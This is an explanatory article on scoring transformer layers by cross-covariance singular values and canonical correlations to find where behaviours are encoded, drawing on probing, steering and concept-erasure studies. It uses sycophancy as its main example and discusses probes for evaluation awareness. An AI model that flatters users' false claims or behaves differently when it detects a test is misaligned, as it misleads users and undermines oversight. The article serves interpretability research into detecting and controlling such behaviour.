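# Using cross-covariance singular values to find the layers that encode a behaviour in a neural network

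## Layers, behaviour labels and the question the method answers

A language model computes its output through a stack of layers, and researchers can record the numbers each layer produces. A layer search uses those recordings to find the layers whose numbers vary with some behaviour of the model, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researcher labels a set of examples by whether they show the behaviour, runs the model on them, and scores each layer by how strongly its numbers vary with the labels. One family of scores comes from the singular values that summarise the cross-covariance, a table of how each number varies with each label. Researchers use the scores to learn where a network represents a behaviour, or to pick a layer at which to intervene to change that behaviour.

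### Layers and activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which then passes through the layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers also contain attention, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector at the last word of a reply can carry information about the preceding question.

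An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a given input at a given token position. The main model in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers each, so a single token yields about 100,000 numbers. The method gives each layer one score, and a plot of the 28 scores against depth is the layer profile.

As Elhage and colleagues point out, information that a layer adds to the running sum stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Neighbouring layers therefore tend to score alike, and the profile may show a plateau rather than a spike. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) measured how well each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separates deceptive from honest examples, and found almost perfect separation at every layer from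 11 to 20.

### A label for sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief at the expense of accuracy, is a convenient example for the whole procedure. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training pairs, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what country the assistant believes it is in. The sycophantic reply agrees on Germany and is labelled 1, while the candid reply names Kyrgyzstan and is labelled 0. The text before the reply is identical in both versions, so any difference between their activations must come from the reply, read in the context of the user's claim.

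Bajwa and Poesio count a reply as sycophantic only if the user's claim is false, and in 29% of their candid examples the assistant agrees with a user who is right. Without such examples, a layer that represented only whether the reply agrees with the user would score highly for sycophancy.

A 0/1 label may also lump several behaviours together. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the model's text distinguished the modes with 57.8% accuracy, but the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. A researcher interested in the difference can replace the single number with a label vector that has one slot for each mode. A behaviour label may therefore be a number, a category or a vector, and the arithmetic below works for all three.

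### How activations and labels vary together

Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. It is positive if one tends to be above its average when the other is, negative if they tend to move in opposite directions, and zero if they have no straight-line relation. Correlation is covariance rescaled to remove the units, so it always lies between −1 and 1. A layer's cross-covariance matrix contains the covariance between each activation coordinate (rows) and each label coordinate (columns).

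Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and each reply is a dot on a plot, red for sycophantic and blue for candid, with equal numbers of each. Within each colour, the horizontal coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because it follows the length of the reply, and the centre of the red dots lies 2 units to the right of the blue centre. The vertical coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the red centre is 1 unit higher. The covariance with the 0/1 label is 0.5 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.25 for the vertical one, and these two numbers make up the whole cross-covariance matrix.

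In practice, the matrix has thousands of rows and sometimes several columns. Singular value decomposition condenses it into paired directions, where a direction is a set of weights that combines many coordinates into one number. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, apply it to the cross-covariance between text representations and attributes such as gender. The first pair gives the combination of activations and the combination of labels that have the largest covariance with each other, when each set of weights has a fixed length. Each later pair has the largest covariance possible for directions at right angles to the earlier ones. A pair's singular value is the covariance between its two combinations. The two-coordinate picture has one pair, with a singular value of about 0.56, and its activation direction puts twice as much weight on the horizontal coordinate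 as on the vertical.

That weighting is awkward. If the dots follow bell curves, guessing a dot's colour from its horizontal position will be right about 54% of the time, compared with about 84% for its vertical position. The singular value still favours the horizontal coordinate because the gap there is larger in absolute terms, even though the spread is much larger than the gap. The singular value also depends on the units. If every number at a layer were ten times as large, the singular value would be too, but the colours would be no easier to guess.

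Whitening deals with both problems. It rescales and rotates the data until the spread is the same in every direction and the coordinates no longer vary together. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes whitening neural-network activations as turning a stretched ellipse of points back into a round cloud. When both the activations and the labels are whitened, the singular values of their cross-covariance are the canonical correlations. The largest is the highest correlation that any weighted mix of activation coordinates can reach with any weighted mix of label coordinates. In the picture it is about 0.71, comes almost entirely from the vertical coordinate, and does not depend on the units.

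*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a network's activations, proves that for category labels the cross-covariance matrix is zero, and so the score is zero, if and only if every category has the same average activation. This is also exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier may still do better. For example, if the activations for sycophantic replies were scattered widely around some point and those for candid replies were clustered tightly around the same point, the score would be zero, but a curved boundary could separate many of them. *MANCE* (2026), a later erasure paper, reports that nonlinear classifiers do recover concepts from such differences in spread after LEACE has made the averages equal. A low score therefore rules out a linear signal but not a nonlinear one.

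### Probes and steering

Most researchers who look for a behaviour in a network's layers use probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from activations. In a typical procedure, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) at each layer and each attention head, labelling sycophantic replies 1 and other replies 0, and compares the classifiers' accuracy on validation data. Researchers can use a canonical correlation to answer nearly the same question, and can calculate it from a formula instead of fitting a classifier at every layer.

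Steering means adding a vector to a layer's activations while the network runs, to change what the network does. The vector is usually the mean difference, which is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) multiply this vector by a strength before adding it. A positive strength pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away.

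### Three claims about one peak

Suppose the profile for sycophancy peaks at layer 19. A reader might take the peak to support any of these claims:

- **Reading.** A linear rule can recover the label from the activations at layer 19.
- **Use.** The network relies on that signal at layer 19 when it produces its reply.
- **Control.** An intervention at layer 19 changes how sycophantic the replies are, by a useful amount and without wrecking the text.

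Cross-covariance and canonical correlation directly measure only reading. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to explain why the other two need different evidence. Associations are on the lowest rung, and the effects of deliberate changes are above them. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. In their example, activations that predict whether a model refuses show that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not whether the layer computes it. An earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both the later activations and the refusal.

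A probe may succeed on examples like those it was fitted to and fail once the inputs change. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses "weak decodability" for success on similar examples. "Strong decodability" requires the same probe to work, without retraining, after the input factors that the feature depends on are changed. For sycophancy, that could mean keeping the reply "Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan" and changing the professor's claim from false to true.

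A signal that can be read from a transformer layer may not be used there, because the residual stream carries signals forward from earlier layers. A signal that layer 12 adds may pass through layer 19 unchanged, and layer 19 will then score well without having produced or used it. But as *LEACE* argues, a network cannot use a concept unless its activations hold information about it. The paper also concedes that the meaning of "use" is often vague. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a linear map could recover whether a statement was true with a score of 1.000, yet small doses of steering along the fitted direction produced no ordered response in the model's truthfulness. This null result is weak evidence that the model did not use the direction, since the unsteered model never answered truthfully in that condition and the test could only have detected an increase.

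A layer's usefulness for reading a behaviour can also differ from its usefulness for steering it. Wang and colleagues say that practitioners commonly choose the layer to steer by probe accuracy, on the rarely tested assumption that the best layer for reading is also the best for steering. The assumption fails for sycophancy in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, where reading works best at layer 19 and steering works best at layers 6 to 10. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector made models perform a task even though the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's output step, could not decode the task. However, the logit lens uses no labels, and a score fitted to labels might have found something there.

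A peak is still useful because it suggests where to intervene. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, treats a representation that predicts a label as a candidate location for intervention, which must then be tested separately. One control Huang recommends is an intervention of the same size in a random direction, since any large enough intervention may disrupt a model's output.

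### Why search, and in what order

The most direct way to find the layer that steers best is to try every layer. Hundia and colleagues tested layers 10 to 31 of three models at five strengths per layer, which makes 110 steered runs for every behaviour on every model. A person or an automated grader must also grade the outputs, and the sweep has to be repeated for each new behaviour or model because the best layer often differs between them. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) swept every layer of seven models and generated 400 responses at each setting. With 400 responses per setting, testing five strengths on every layer of a 32-layer model would take 64,000 responses.

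Scoring the layers takes far less computation. One pass of the model over each example gives the activations of every layer, and the rest is matrix arithmetic. Hundia and colleagues rank layers by the gap between the two groups along the mean difference, divided by their spread, a score closely related to canonical correlation. Steering then takes 5 runs at the top-ranked layer alone, or 15 at the top three.

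In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) scored the layers of 11 speech models by their canonical correlation with labels for speech sounds and words. For two model families, they also trained a separate predictor on single layers and measured its performance. The word scores and the predictor's performance ranked the layers similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 over ten pairings of model and task. This is good evidence that the scores identify layers that are useful for prediction, but not that those layers are useful for steering, because the study did not alter the activations.

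A full search runs in this order:

1. Define the behaviour, collect examples with and without it, and label them.
2. Run the model on every example and record the activations of all layers at the chosen token positions.
3. Compute each layer's cross-covariance matrix with the labels, and its singular values.
4. Whiten, compute the canonical correlations, and plot the layer profile.
5. Check with held-out examples and shuffled labels that the peak is more than sampling noise.
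6. Remove or alter the signal at the high-scoring layers and see whether the behaviour changes.
7. Steer at a short list of layers and compare the effects.
8. Fix the layer, direction and strength, then test the intervention on new prompts and on abilities it should leave alone.

No single paper sets out this sequence as a standard method. The decomposition in step 3 appears in concept erasure, where Shao and colleagues use it to find and delete the directions that vary most with a protected attribute. The profiles in step 4 have a precedent in speech research by Pasad and colleagues, and the last two steps come from the steering literature. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) come close to combining these steps in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, where they decompose cross-covariance matrices to make a language model more truthful and less biased. However,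 their matrices relate the model's ordinary activations to its activations for good or bad answers, whereas a layer search relates activations to labels.

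## Choosing labels and recording activations

A layer scores highly when its activations differ between examples with different labels, whatever the reason. If the sycophantic replies in a dataset are also longer, or mostly about geography, a layer that represents length or subject matter will score highly for sycophancy. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on the examples, labels and token positions the researcher chooses.

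### Written pairs and the model's own replies

The quickest labels come from contrast pairs, which are two texts written to differ in little besides the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a free-form pair for positive sentiment in which one speaker is happy because it is sunny and the other is unhappy because it is raining, so the texts differ in weather as well as mood. A multiple-choice pair has the same question and options but a different chosen answer. As *AmbiSteer* (2026) points out, this gives a more controlled contrast, but the resulting direction comes from answer letters and must later work on open-ended text.

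Contrast pairs show how activations differ when the model reads a sycophantic reply instead of a candid one, but the model might never write such a reply itself. To study how the model behaves, a researcher can collect its replies and have a judge, usually another language model, label them. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. The model under study then writes the next reply, and GPT-5 labels the conversation sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. The "neither" label keeps ambiguous replies out of both groups.

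A human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 88% of a random sample. If the other 12% were GPT-5's errors and were split evenly between two classes of equal size, the gap between the class averages would shrink by 24%. That would lower the whole layer profile without moving its peak. Errors that depend on topic or wording are a bigger problem, because they add a signal that may be strongest at a different layer.

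Researchers can also instruct the model to produce both kinds of reply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the model answer each user prompt under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), one aligned and one malicious. It labels each reply according to which system prompt the model received. If that prompt is still in the context when the researcher records the activations, a layer can score highly just by representing the instruction.

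The source of the text also affects how well a result generalises. According to Paper Notes' summary, *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* compares probes trained on replies the model gave naturally, under an incentive or when instructed, and on text from elsewhere. Probes for behaviours evident in the text itself held up well in new domains, but probes for sycophancy and deception were fragile.

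Labels for the prompt and labels for the reply can also disagree. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built a direction at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts, framed either as a real user's request or as an evaluator's. GPT-5.4 then graded the models' replies from 0 to 3 for signs that the model thought it was being tested. Across six models and all layers, the rank correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and the grade of its reply stayed below 0.19. One reason may be that at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. When 6% of the grades are above zero, even a perfect ordering gives a rank correlation of only about 0.41. It is therefore worth checking the distribution of judge scores before using them as labels.

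### Binary, graded and vector labels

A graded label lets the score detect a trend, rather than only a difference between two averages as with a 0/1 label. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) sorts replies into reject, neutral and sycophantic, and trains a three-way probe at 11 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Suppose the three groups are equally large and the researcher codes reject replies as −1, neutral replies as 0 and sycophantic replies as 1. The covariance then equals a third of the difference between the sycophantic and reject averages, and the neutral average drops out. The covariance is therefore the same whether the neutral average lies halfway between the other two or far off to the side. The researcher can detect this difference by using a label vector with one entry per category. The single number is better for testing whether activations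 shift steadily as replies become more sycophantic.

Behaviours that share a name can also have different vectors. Baez and colleagues trained probes on factual sycophancy (giving in on a false claim) and tested them on opinion sycophancy (adopting the user's view after first staying neutral). They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The factual probes scored 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama. A single sycophancy label therefore merges two largely different signals in Llama, and a profile for the merged label could hide that they peak at different depths. A probe trained on a mixture of both kinds still reached 0.92 on each, so a high score for the merged label does not show that the model has one common signal.

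### Residual stream or component output

Most studies record the residual stream, which shows where a signal is available but not which layer added it. To find where a signal enters, a researcher can record what a single attention head adds to the stream, or what the layer's MLP (the part that processes each token's vector separately) adds. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares probes on the residual stream, attention heads and MLPs in Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers in every case, but only a few attention heads carried a strong signal, so an average over all the heads in a layer could easily miss it.

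### Which token to read

In these models, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In contrast pairs like the one about Bishkek, the two versions are identical up to the reply, so their activations at the last token of the prompt are identical too. The score there is exactly zero at every layer, whether or not the model was going to be sycophantic.

To test whether a layer predicts sycophancy before the model starts writing, the researcher needs many different prompts, with labels taken from the model's own replies. Recording activations at the end of a reply tests instead whether the layer distinguishes sycophantic from candid text that has already been written. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives every token the label of the whole reply. Its main test falls between these two points,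 using only tokens 5% to 10% of the way through a reply, when most of it has not yet been written.

Even within the prompt, moving the recording position by a few tokens can change which concept the activations reflect. Chat models wrap each user message in template tokens, which mark where the message ends and the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template in three models. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so they looked at exceptions to separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the template, their activations were close to those of other accepted requests. Harmless requests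 that the model refused followed the same pattern. A researcher who records the earlier token may therefore mistake harmfulness for refusal, and a dataset without such exceptions would not reveal the mistake.

For replies, the usual choice is between the last token and an average over all of them. The better choice depends on how the behaviour is spread through the text:

- Sycophancy about a fact often hinges on one answer word. Bajwa and Poesio got their best results from the last token, which came shortly after the answer. Averaging diluted the signal with template text that all the replies shared.
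- The language of a text shows in every word. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averages worked better than the last token, which is often just punctuation.
- Some features are active on only a few tokens. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, worked with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features of which few are active at once. They picked features that correlate with good outcomes and used them for steering. Gemma-2 2B refused 45% of a set of harmful requests without steering, 68% when they took each feature's maximum over the reply, and none when they took its average. The pooling also affected the steering strength, so the collapse may not be due to the choice of features alone.

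The token position can change the shape of a layer profile. In Nemotron3-49B, one of Heidari and colleagues' models, last-token activations separated tests from ordinary use in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, which then fell to around chance. Activations averaged over tokens also separated them in the middle layers. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compared several template tokens at the end of the prompt for 512 concepts and found that the choice of token could greatly affect steering.

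Researchers should also check that they are recording activations from the intended token. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a fixed position often landed on padding (filler that makes inputs equally long) or on the end-of-sequence marker. The paper instead located the closing bracket of the selected answer separately for each model architecture.

### Format, length and topic

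A probe can score almost perfectly while detecting something other than the intended behaviour. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell test questions from ordinary requests. The questions came from standard benchmarks and the requests from a collection of real chats, so the groups differed in layout as well as purpose. The probe at layer 24 correctly classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions. But when Devbunova had ordinary requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, it classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe was responding to layout rather than style. The failure was about equally bad at every layer, so the profile of scores across layers did not reveal the problem.

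Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout cut the error from 94.5% to 7.2%. Some of the improvement may have come from recognising sources, because all the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset that was also in the training data. The experiment still shows that pairing each label with each layout removes a shortcut that the original data allowed.

Devbunova had already matched the two training groups for length by sorting the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drawing the same number of chat requests from each, so length was not the explanation. Without matching, it often could be, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat request had 113. Baez and colleagues trimmed their data until the average number of tokens per conversation was about the same for sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples. Equal averages are a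 weaker safeguard, since one class could still contain more very short and very long conversations. Baez and colleagues also controlled for topic, the wording of the pushback and the number of turns, among other things, and acknowledge that subtle differences probably remain.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how topic imbalance affects steering. When about 90% of the examples came from one topic cluster, the steering score of an uncorrected mean-shift vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85. Using true topic labels to remove the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The paper tested only steering, but topic imbalance can also distort a layer's cross-covariance with a 0/1 label, which depends on the same kind of averages.

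Another difficulty with labels from a model's own behaviour is that the researcher does not control which prompts end up in each class. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model's failures are concentrated in one category of question, a contrast between failures and successes will capture the category. For example, if a model often gives in to users about history but rarely about arithmetic, the sycophancy label will partly be a label for history. One remedy is to take equal numbers of failures and successes from each category. Similarly, if the examples come from several fine-tuned models, the label may just identify which model produced each example.

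### The answer-polarity axis

Balancing a format removes it from the average but not from the individual examples. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rule for choosing steering layers, shows this with about 700 contrast pairs per task. Each pair has one question, followed by Yes in one version and No in the other. Yes fits the target behaviour for half of the questions, and No fits it for the other half.

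Take the activation for the fitting answer and subtract the activation for the other one. The question is the same in both, so the difference *d* has two parts:

*d* = ±*t* + *b*

Here *t* is the difference between ending on Yes and ending on No, and *b* is the part that belongs to the behaviour. The sign is plus when Yes is the fitting answer and minus when No is, so it depends only on the question's wording. Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of *t* the answer-polarity axis. The differences split along this axis into two groups of 350, with the same split at all 32 layers.

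The positive and negative *t* terms cancel when averaged over all pairs. Neither the mean difference nor the cross-covariance with a 0/1 behaviour label, which is proportional to it, therefore contains *t*. Nguyen and colleagues confirm that the axis carries almost no information about the behaviour. However, the terms cancel only if Yes is the fitting answer in half the pairs. If it were the fitting answer in 60% of them, the mean difference would include 0.2*t*, which could be large compared with the part due to the behaviour.

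Even in balanced data, answer polarity adds to the spread within each class, because both classes contain Yes and No endings. It can therefore affect any score that takes this spread into account. It could also mislead a researcher who applied singular value decomposition to the pair differences themselves instead of to their cross-covariance with the labels, because the leading direction might then be answer polarity.

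Steering can work better for some answer letters or words than for others, even when they are balanced across examples. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised which letter or word stood for the behaviour and still found this difference. In some datasets, it explained much of the variation in steering's effect between examples.

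### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

The most important comparison for sycophancy is with correct agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) classifies replies by whether they agree with the user and whether they are correct. It calls agreement with a false claim sycophantic and agreement with a true claim genuine.

They also had to separate sycophancy from ignorance, since a model may agree with a false claim because it lacks the relevant knowledge. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when asked neutrally. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as its closest rival and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

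Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets to compute one direction for sycophantic agreement and one for genuine agreement in each layer of Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The two directions were almost the same in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. They moved somewhat closer again from layer 30 onward. The same early overlap and later split appeared in four other models.

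In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier identified 99.8% of disagreements correctly but distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. In late layers, it made that distinction correctly 93% of the time. If disagreements had been the only negative examples, the early layers would have seemed to detect sycophancy very well. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their best-reading layer may be as deep as layer 19 of 32 partly because their own negatives include genuine agreements.

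### A checklist for the dataset

1. Balance the classes. Within each class, also balance anything else that could predict the label, such as the topic, the answer letter and whether the user is right.
2. Match length and format. Compare whole distributions of length, and include examples in which the usual format goes with the opposite label.
3. Split the data by item. All paraphrases of a question, both halves of a contrast pair and all tokens of a reply belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a probe can do well on the test by recognising a question it has already seen.
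4. Hold out a second dataset with a different source and wording. Bajwa and Poesio's best sycophancy probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on data like its training set and 0.879 on a separate set of maths questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt and found that the resulting steering vectors often pointed in different directions, although each had the intended effect on average. A layer that scores highly with only one type of prompt may be responding to the prompt.

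## Computing the cross-covariance and reading its singular values

With labels and recorded activations in hand, the researcher computes one cross-covariance matrix for each layer, using the same examples every time.

### The matrix and its parts

Suppose there are *n* examples. Example *i* has an activation *x*ᵢ, a list of *d* numbers, and a label *z*ᵢ, a list of *k* numbers. Write *x̄* and *z̄* for the averages over all examples. The cross-covariance matrix is

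*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)ᵀ

Each term multiplies every activation coordinate of one example by every label coordinate, so *C* has *d* rows and *k* columns. Its singular value decomposition is

*C* = *USV*ᵀ

- The columns of *U*, the left singular vectors, are directions among the activations. They have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other.
- The columns of *V*, the right singular vectors, are sets of weights on the label coordinates.
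- *S* holds the singular values, from largest to smallest. Each one is the covariance between the activations projected onto a left vector and the labels projected onto the matching right vector.

Flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a pair leaves *C* unchanged, so the decomposition does not determine which end of a direction corresponds to the behaviour. Projecting the class averages onto the direction shows which end it is.

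The squared singular values of *C* have the same sum as its squared entries. To summarise a layer in one number, a researcher can take the largest singular value, which measures the strongest single relation, or the square root of this sum, which measures all the relations together. Both take little compute, because the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of *C*ᵀ*C*, which is a 3 × 3 matrix if the label has three coordinates, however wide the layer is.

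Forgetting to subtract the averages adds an extra term, *x̄z̄*ᵀ, which can produce the largest singular value despite being unrelated to the behaviour. This may have happened when Shao and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, using 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 with women. A linear classifier still separated the two groups perfectly after they deleted the first singular direction, and its accuracy fell to 50.2% only when they also deleted the second. A centred label with two classes gives only one direction to delete, so the first direction was probably the average word vector.

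### Two classes

Let the label be 1 for a fraction *p* of the examples and 0 for the rest, with average activations *μ*₁ and *μ*₀. The matrix then has a single column:

*C* = E[*xz*] − E[*x*]E[*z*] = *pμ*₁ − *p*(*pμ*₁ + (1 − *p*)*μ*₀) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

This is the mean difference times a constant. The decomposition only splits the column into a direction and a length. The left singular vector is the mean difference scaled to length 1, the right singular vector is the number 1, and the only singular value is *p*(1 − *p*) times the length of the mean difference. In the earlier picture of red and blue dots, the mean difference is (2, 1) and *p* is one half, so the singular value is 0.25 × √5, or about 0.56.

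For a 0/1 label, the singular value at each layer measures how far apart the average activations for the two label values are. A researcher could compute that distance directly and get the same information without the decomposition.

The constant does not move the peak, because the same examples are used for every layer, but it does affect comparisons between datasets. It is 0.25 if half the examples show the behaviour and 0.09 if a tenth do, so the same mean difference gives a singular value only 36% as large in the second case. Compared with a single column of 0s and 1s, coding the labels as −1 and 1 doubles the singular value, and using two columns, one for each class, multiplies it by √2.

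### Three or more classes

With *K* classes, the usual label is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for the example's class and 0 in the others. The proof in *LEACE* gives the column for class *j*:

*C*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ(*μ*ⱼ − *x̄*)

Here *p*ⱼ is the fraction of examples in class *j* and *μ*ⱼ is the average activation for that class. The columns add up to zero because the weighted class averages add up to the overall average. The other columns therefore determine the last one, so at most *K* − 1 singular values can be above zero.

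Suppose the classes are disagreement with the user, genuine agreement and sycophantic agreement, all equally common. In a layer with two coordinates, their averages are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The overall average is (0, 0), and the matrix is a third of the class averages set side by side:

| | Disagreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal coordinate | 0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
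| Vertical coordinate | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 |

The rows are at right angles, so the singular values are their lengths, √6/3 ≈ 0.816 and √2/3 ≈ 0.471. The first left singular vector is the horizontal axis, and its right singular vector has label weights proportional to (2, −1, −1), which contrast disagreement with both kinds of agreement. The second left singular vector is the vertical axis, with label weights proportional to (0, 1, −1), which contrast genuine with sycophantic agreement.

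A layer that represented only whether the reply agrees would have a substantial first singular value and a second near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results imply roughly this for early layers, where their directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement almost coincide. If the researcher had used a 0/1 label for sycophancy, the mean difference would have mixed the two contrasts in equal parts, and its length could have peaked at an early layer because of agreement alone.

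Each column of this matrix is scaled by the class frequency *p*ⱼ, so rare classes contribute little. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses √*p*ⱼ instead, which amounts to whitening the labels but not the activations. If two classes make up 2% and 49% of the examples, this change raises the weight of the rare class relative to the common one from 0.04 to 0.20.

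Kumar and colleagues applied their version to arithmetic in three language models, decomposing the class averages for quantities such as the units digit of the answer. They counted a quantity as decodable if at least the first singular value exceeded nearly all of those from shuffled labels. With unaltered activations, only 20 of the 1,465 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity that had enough examples to test failed. Testing only whether a layer has any signal would therefore hardly distinguish one layer from another, so a layer search needs a score that measures how strong the signal is.

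### From concept erasure to layer scores

Shao and colleagues call their method of deleting the leading left singular directions spectral attribute removal (SAL). The theorem in *LEACE* explains why it works by showing that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess once the cross-covariance is zero. The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on the class's average activation. If all the class averages are equal, the predictor gives every class the same average output, and always predicting that output does at least as well under any convex loss, including the usual training losses for classifiers.

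The theorem establishes what a zero score means but does not rank scores above zero. Its guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the matrix. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) estimated the directions on one set of examples, trained probes on a second and tested them on a third. In a speech model, the probes could still recover some of the information that LEACE was meant to remove.

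Their results also suggest that the left singular vectors may not be the only directions that represent a behaviour. In BERT, an older language model, they found two different sets of directions for gender, one with logistic regression and one with LEACE. A probe restricted to either set predicted gender just as well as a probe on the full representation. Much of the information about gender also lay outside the set found with logistic regression. A behaviour may likewise be readable from several directions in the same layer, and the cross-covariance picks out only those that join the class averages.

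Qiu and colleagues' spectral editing of activations (SEA) method pairs a prompt's activations with those for the same prompt plus an answer, rather than with labels. Its cross-covariance matrices are *d* × *d* and can have thousands of nonzero singular values. Many of these may reflect the prompt, because a question about geography affects both sets of activations whether or not the answer is true. So a large singular value in SEA is not evidence that a layer distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

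SEA changes behaviour in some settings. Using it to edit 21 layers of Llama-2-chat-7B raised the model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 36.96 to 39.41. SEA worked less well when *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used it to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express emotions. It raised the score from 16.5 to 17.7 out of 100, while the mean difference raised it to 58.6.

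*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adapts SEA to make a model attend more to chosen parts of its prompt. The method decomposes a matrix for every layer and attention head, using the keys (the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives). It selects heads to edit by a different measure, the average distance between a token's key when the prompt's question is relevant to it and when it is not. Unlike the mean difference, this average can be large even if the keys move in opposite directions for different tokens, so a head can be selected without any consistent shift in its keys.

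### Richer labels and slower decay

A label can also be a long vector with no fixed classes. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove information about users from representations of their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, without labelling anyone's gender or country. Their method, H-SAL, replaces the label with a vector that encodes the user's self-description. For Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics site, the singular values decay gradually instead of stopping after one or two. Shao, Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that information about users is spread over many directions.

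Some of that difference comes from the labels themselves. A 0/1 label gives at most one nonzero singular value, however many directions the model uses, while a long text vector can give hundreds. Sampling noise also adds a tail of small values. Still, when the singular values decay slowly, it is risky to score a layer by the largest one, which may be a small part of the total.

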